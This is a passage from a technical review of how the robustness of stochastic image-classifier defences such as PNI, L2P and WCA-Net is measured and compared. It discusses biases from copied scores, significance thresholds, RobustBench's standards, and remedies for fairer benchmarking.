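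This is probably because with $\kappa=0$, the attack stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two classes, and new noise can easily push it back. With $\kappa=5$, L2P's accuracy fell to 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues copied the scores for $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 5 and added WCA-Net's, which ranged from 89.4% to 55.0%. These scores depend heavily on how far past the boundary the attacker chose to go, so they are weak evidence of which defence is hardest to fool.

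### The highest-figure rule

For their summary table, Jeddi and colleagues used the highest accuracy in the literature for each defence, or their own result if it was higher. This rule sensibly avoids judging a competing defence by a badly trained copy. It raised the figure for Adv-BNN most, from the 45.4% listed in a paper by He and colleagues to 54.62%.

The rule also creates a bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true value. If scores vary around the same true value with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of two is 0.6 points too high on average, and the highest of ten is 1.5 points too high. A defence that many people have retrained therefore has an advantage over one with a single score.

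More seriously, the rule favours weak attacks. Suppose a model has 50% robust accuracy under one attack and 40% under a stronger one. Both figures are upper bounds on the same quantity, so 40% is closer to the true value, but the rule selects 50%. Under this rule, the diffusion defence DiffPure would keep its original robust accuracy of 70.64%, although a later attack with better gradients lowered the measured accuracy to 46.84%.

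When several attacks are run on one checkpoint, the lowest score is the most informative, provided that chance errors from repeated noise draws haven't lowered it. The mean is the natural summary for several training runs of one method, and choosing the highest or lowest score would introduce a bias.

The summary table also uses a different network in almost every row. PNI's 49.1% comes from a network with 4.3 million parameters, and L2P's 56.3% from one with 11.2 million. The main comparison in the same paper is a better basis for judging the two defences because it tests both on the larger network, where PNI reaches 49.42% and L2P 56.06%.

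Retraining every defence a fixed number of times and reporting the mean scores avoids selecting for lucky scores and weak attacks. But a researcher may train their own method well and the others badly, and reporting means doesn't protect competing defences from this as using the highest figure for each defence does.

### How a table error can spread

Adv-BNN's score of 54.62% is itself doubtful, because the same figure appears six times in the L2P preprint, for both Adv-BNN and L2P on three networks.

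Since PGD should lower accuracy further than FGSM does, the gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of which entries are wrong.

| Defence | FGSM score minus PGD score, other five networks | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 5.6 to 7.8 points | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Adv-BNN | 4.8 to 8.0 points | −4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The repeated value looks plausible for L2P but too high for Adv-BNN on all three networks. If the usual gap applied to ResNet-56, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy there would be about 50% to 53%.

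The ResNet-56 score was Adv-BNN's joint highest, so the highest-figure rule put it in the summary table. Eustratiadis and colleagues list the same pair of scores for Adv-BNN, 77.2% clean and 54.6% robust accuracy, but give the network as VGG-16. The PNI paper used VGG-16 and reported 79.7% and 45.4%, so the row seems to combine a network from one paper with scores from another. Someone who retrained Adv-BNN on VGG-16 and got 46% robust accuracy might look for a mistake in their own program, even though their result would be close to the only figure for that network in these papers.

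The rule makes this kind of spread more likely because it selects only misprints that raise a score. The harm is limited in this case, since WCA-Net's published lead over Adv-BNN is at least about 17 points with either figure for ResNet-56. The conference version of the L2P paper may have corrected the repeated scores, so it is worth comparing the two versions before citing them as an error.

### What RobustBench standardises

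RobustBench was designed to avoid most of these problems. Croce and colleagues themselves run AutoAttack on the submitted checkpoints, with one perturbation limit for each dataset and type of attack. They also provide a PyTorch library that loads many of the models and handles differences such as how each network normalises images. Developers who haven't shared a checkpoint can temporarily enter their own AutoAttack score, but the leaderboard marks it as unverified.

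Unlike the highest-figure rule, the leaderboard uses the lower figure. If another attack reduces a defence's robust accuracy below the AutoAttack result, Croce and colleagues list that lower figure as the best known robust accuracy.

Measurements of the same deterministic model can agree closely. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the developers' own scores were 0.01 to 0.06 points below RobustBench's, even though the developers had added another attack to AutoAttack. The random choices in the attack therefore probably have very little effect on these scores.

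AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. It reduced one model's robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.5%, but running AutoAttack's black-box component, the Square Attack, with 30 restarts reduced it further to 7.4%. After this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning for whenever the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with the gradient-based attacks. The original WCA-Net scored 22 points lower under the Square Attack than under PGD, over 100 times that threshold.

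RobustBench standardises the measurement but leaves training to the developers. The models differ in their networks and training data, and the scores don't show how much a model's result would change if it were trained again. In 2021, the top two models on CIFAR-10 were 0.7 points apart. That is enough to rank the two checkpoints, but the second method might have come first if both teams had retrained their models.

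The leaderboard's 2021 rules exclude models with random predictions, so PNI, L2P, SE-SNN, WCA-Net, Adv-BNN and DiffPure are ineligible. One reason for the exclusion is that averaging gradients over noise draws isn't always enough to attack such models properly.

The format of an older project, RobustML, might suit stochastic defences better. It collects claims about defences together with other people's attacks on them, and doesn't require a standard attack. However, according to Croce and colleagues, people don't submit evaluations often enough for it to give a full picture of the field.

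### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher trains two defences $n$ times each, and the robust accuracy of each varies between runs with standard deviation $s$. At 95% confidence, the difference between the two means stands out from chance if it exceeds

$$t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. With few runs $t$ is large, because the researcher also has to estimate $s$ from those runs. For three runs per defence $t$ is 2.78, so with $s=1$ the threshold is $2.78\times 0.816$, or about 2.3 points.

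| Runs per defence | Threshold if $s$ = 1 point | Threshold if $s$ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A real difference can easily fall below the threshold. If one defence is truly 2.3 points better, a comparison with three runs of each will detect the difference only about half the time.

Copied scores make the comparison less precise. Suppose the researcher trains a new defence three times and compares its mean score with a published score from a single run. The researcher can estimate how much scores vary only from the three new runs, so the threshold rises from 2.3 to about 5.0 points, even if both defences vary equally.

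A table with many defences also needs a higher threshold. Four defences make six pairs, and if all four are equally good, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one pair will seem to differ. With three runs per defence and a standard deviation of one point, a threshold of about 2.8 points keeps that chance below 5%.

### Applying this to L2P and PNI

Jeddi and colleagues claim that L2P makes networks 4–7% more robust against FGSM and PGD. In the full paper, they describe this as its advantage over PNI. The detailed scores show a wider range, from 3.9 to 8.4 points for FGSM and from 5.2 to 11.1 for PGD.

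If each method had three training runs and a standard deviation of one point, the whole range of 4 to 7 points would be above the 2.3-point threshold. With a standard deviation of two points, the threshold would double and the lower end of the range would fall below it. The papers don't give the actual standard deviation across training runs, because their ± figures probably cover repeated tests of one trained network.

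Results on different networks can partly replace repeated training runs. L2P's lead under PGD, excluding the three networks with the repeated score, is as follows.

| Network | PNI | L2P | Lead | Who trained PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.90% | 51.13% | 5.2 | He and colleagues |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 46.70% | 53.32% | 6.6 | He and colleagues |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 46.10% | 54.29% | 8.2 | He and colleagues |
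| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 49.10% | 55.75% | 6.7 | He and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 49.42% | 56.06% | 6.6 | Jeddi and colleagues |

L2P's average lead is 6.7 points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.3 if we treat the five networks as independent repeats, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it. The variation in the lead also suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points for each method, though this estimate is very rough because it comes from only five networks.

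L2P's lead over PNI on ResNet-18, where one lab trained both defences, is almost the same as its average lead over the copied PNI scores, which is mild evidence that copying didn't distort the comparison much. But Jeddi and colleagues used PNI's original training settings for PNI and their own for L2P, so L2P may have gained from longer training on all five networks. More runs with the same settings wouldn't remove any such advantage.

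The choice of attack probably matters more here than chance. With gradients averaged over 80 noise draws, L2P's lead fell to 4.7 points. In the 2022 retraining study, L2P was ahead of PNI under ten-step PGD but almost 11 points behind it under the "PGD-100" attack.

### Drift that cancels and drift that doesn't

The measured robust accuracy of a retrained defence $m$ can be written as

$$\hat{R}_m = R_m + s + d_m + e_m .$$

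Here $R_m$ is the accuracy that a faithful copy would have on average, and $s$ now stands for a shift that affects every defence in the same lab. The term $d_m$ is a shift that affects only this defence, and $e_m$ is random variation between runs. The difference between defences A and B is then

$$\hat{R}_A-\hat{R}_B=(R_A-R_B)+(d_A-d_B)+(e_A-e_B).$$

The shared shift $s$ cancels. If a lab's software puts every defence three points below its published score, the differences between defences will still be right. If a mistake lowers only one defence's score by three points, any comparison with that defence will be off by three points. More training runs reduce the random term but don't change $d_A-d_B$.

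In the 2022 study, WCA-Net's score under ten-step PGD fell by 9.7 points while L2P's stayed the same, so WCA-Net's lead shrank from 15.3 to 5.6 points. If both scores had fallen equally, the lead would not have changed, and a reader interested only in the ranking could have ignored the drop.

When a table combines scores from several papers, each lab has its own value of $s$, so the shifts no longer cancel. The comparison can then be wrong even if every score was measured correctly.

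Some shared settings affect defences differently. For example, applying weight decay to every parameter suits WCA-Net but weakens PNI's noise. Training every defence with the same program is therefore not always a fair test, and each defence should keep the settings that its noise needs.

### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
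| Retrain every defence in one program | Shared differences in training and measurement | Mistakes in one copy, unequal tuning | Many long training runs |
| Attack the authors' checkpoints | Faulty copies, differences in measurement | Different networks and training, luck in the original run | Attack time, if checkpoints exist |
| Report published and retrained scores together | Hidden gaps between the two | Which score is right | Almost none after retraining |
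| Train baselines without the defence | Faults that affect every model | Faults in one defence | A few extra runs |

Retraining every defence gives the cleanest comparison of methods. Three runs each of PNI, L2P, SE-SNN, WCA-Net and standard adversarial training make 15 runs. Nine of them involve adversarial training, which is much slower than training without adversarial examples.

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* compares PNI with RobustNet, a defence with hand-set noise, and uses the same seven-step PGD attack for all adversarial training. Under PGD, PNI did better than the usual RobustNet, which, unlike PNI, does not include adversarial training. When RobustNet was also trained adversarially, it did better than PNI on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Copying figures from the two original papers into one table would have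 made PNI's noise seem responsible for an advantage that probably came from adversarial training.

Unequal tuning is the main risk of retraining every defence. A researcher might try ten settings for their own defence and one for each competitor. Even if the settings make no difference, choosing the best of ten runs with a standard deviation of one point adds about 1.5 points to the reported score. The researcher can remove this advantage by giving every defence the same number of attempts, choosing between them on validation images, and then retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds.

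Using the original papers' checkpoints takes less compute than retraining and avoids disputes about faulty copies. However, these checkpoints are less useful for comparing methods, because the original teams may have trained different networks for different numbers of epochs.

Reporting both scores takes little extra work and shows readers which comparisons depend on the retraining. A table with 71.4% and 61.7% for WCA-Net would have shown that the defence kept its rank but that its lead changed. For each score, readers also need to know who trained the model and which attack produced the result. Eustratiadis and colleagues name the source of most competitors' scores in their direct comparisons with stochastic defences. For their broader table, they note only that "some results" come from the PNI paper and that the attacks used 7, 10 or 20 steps, without saying which rows each applies to.

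Baselines let readers compare gains as well as raw scores. On ResNet-18, Jeddi and colleagues measured 43.9% for ordinary adversarial training, to which PNI added 5.5 points and L2P added 12.2. A fault in their training program that lowered all three scores equally would not change these gains. An undefended network provides a check on the attack, because its robust accuracy should be close to zero under a strong attack. If it isn't, the attack needs checking before anyone compares defences.

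A researcher who can't retrain every defence could retrain the one or two closest competitors and copy the other scores, labelling them as copied. A three-point lead over the best current defence may depend on the training seed, but a 30-point lead over an old one is unlikely to.

### Towards a common standard for noisy models

A leaderboard for stochastic defences would need rules for the noise as well as the attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources with an accompanying testing program, proposes at least 50 noise draws. Eustratiadis and colleagues used the same number for gradients, after finding that WCA-Net's accuracy stopped changing at about 40. But Talluri gives no calculation for the figure, and his evidence on stochastic defences comes mainly from diffusion purification. The rules would also need to specify how to combine the draws, because 50 draws give very different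 scores under a majority vote and a worst-case rule.

Lucas and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomness makes defences harder to evaluate, and the difficulty of comparing these four defences supports that view. But Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some methods need it to prove a minimum level of robustness, so excluding all noisy models also excludes some useful ones.

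One possible compromise is to draw the noise once, save it as part of the model, and test the result as an ordinary deterministic network. This is simple for PNI, because noisy weights are just another set of weights. It is even simpler for WCA-Net. With fixed noise $z$, its output becomes

$$W\big(f(x)+z\big)+b = Wf(x)+(Wz+b),$$

so the noise only changes the bias of the final layer. AutoAttack could test both models without averaging over noise, and several saved draws would show how much the score depends on the noise.

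These scores would measure robustness against an attacker who knows the noise in advance, so they could understate a defence's protection in normal use, but all the defences would face the same test. For WCA-Net, a low score would mean that most of its robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise, since changing a bias does little to protect a network whose other weights are vulnerable.
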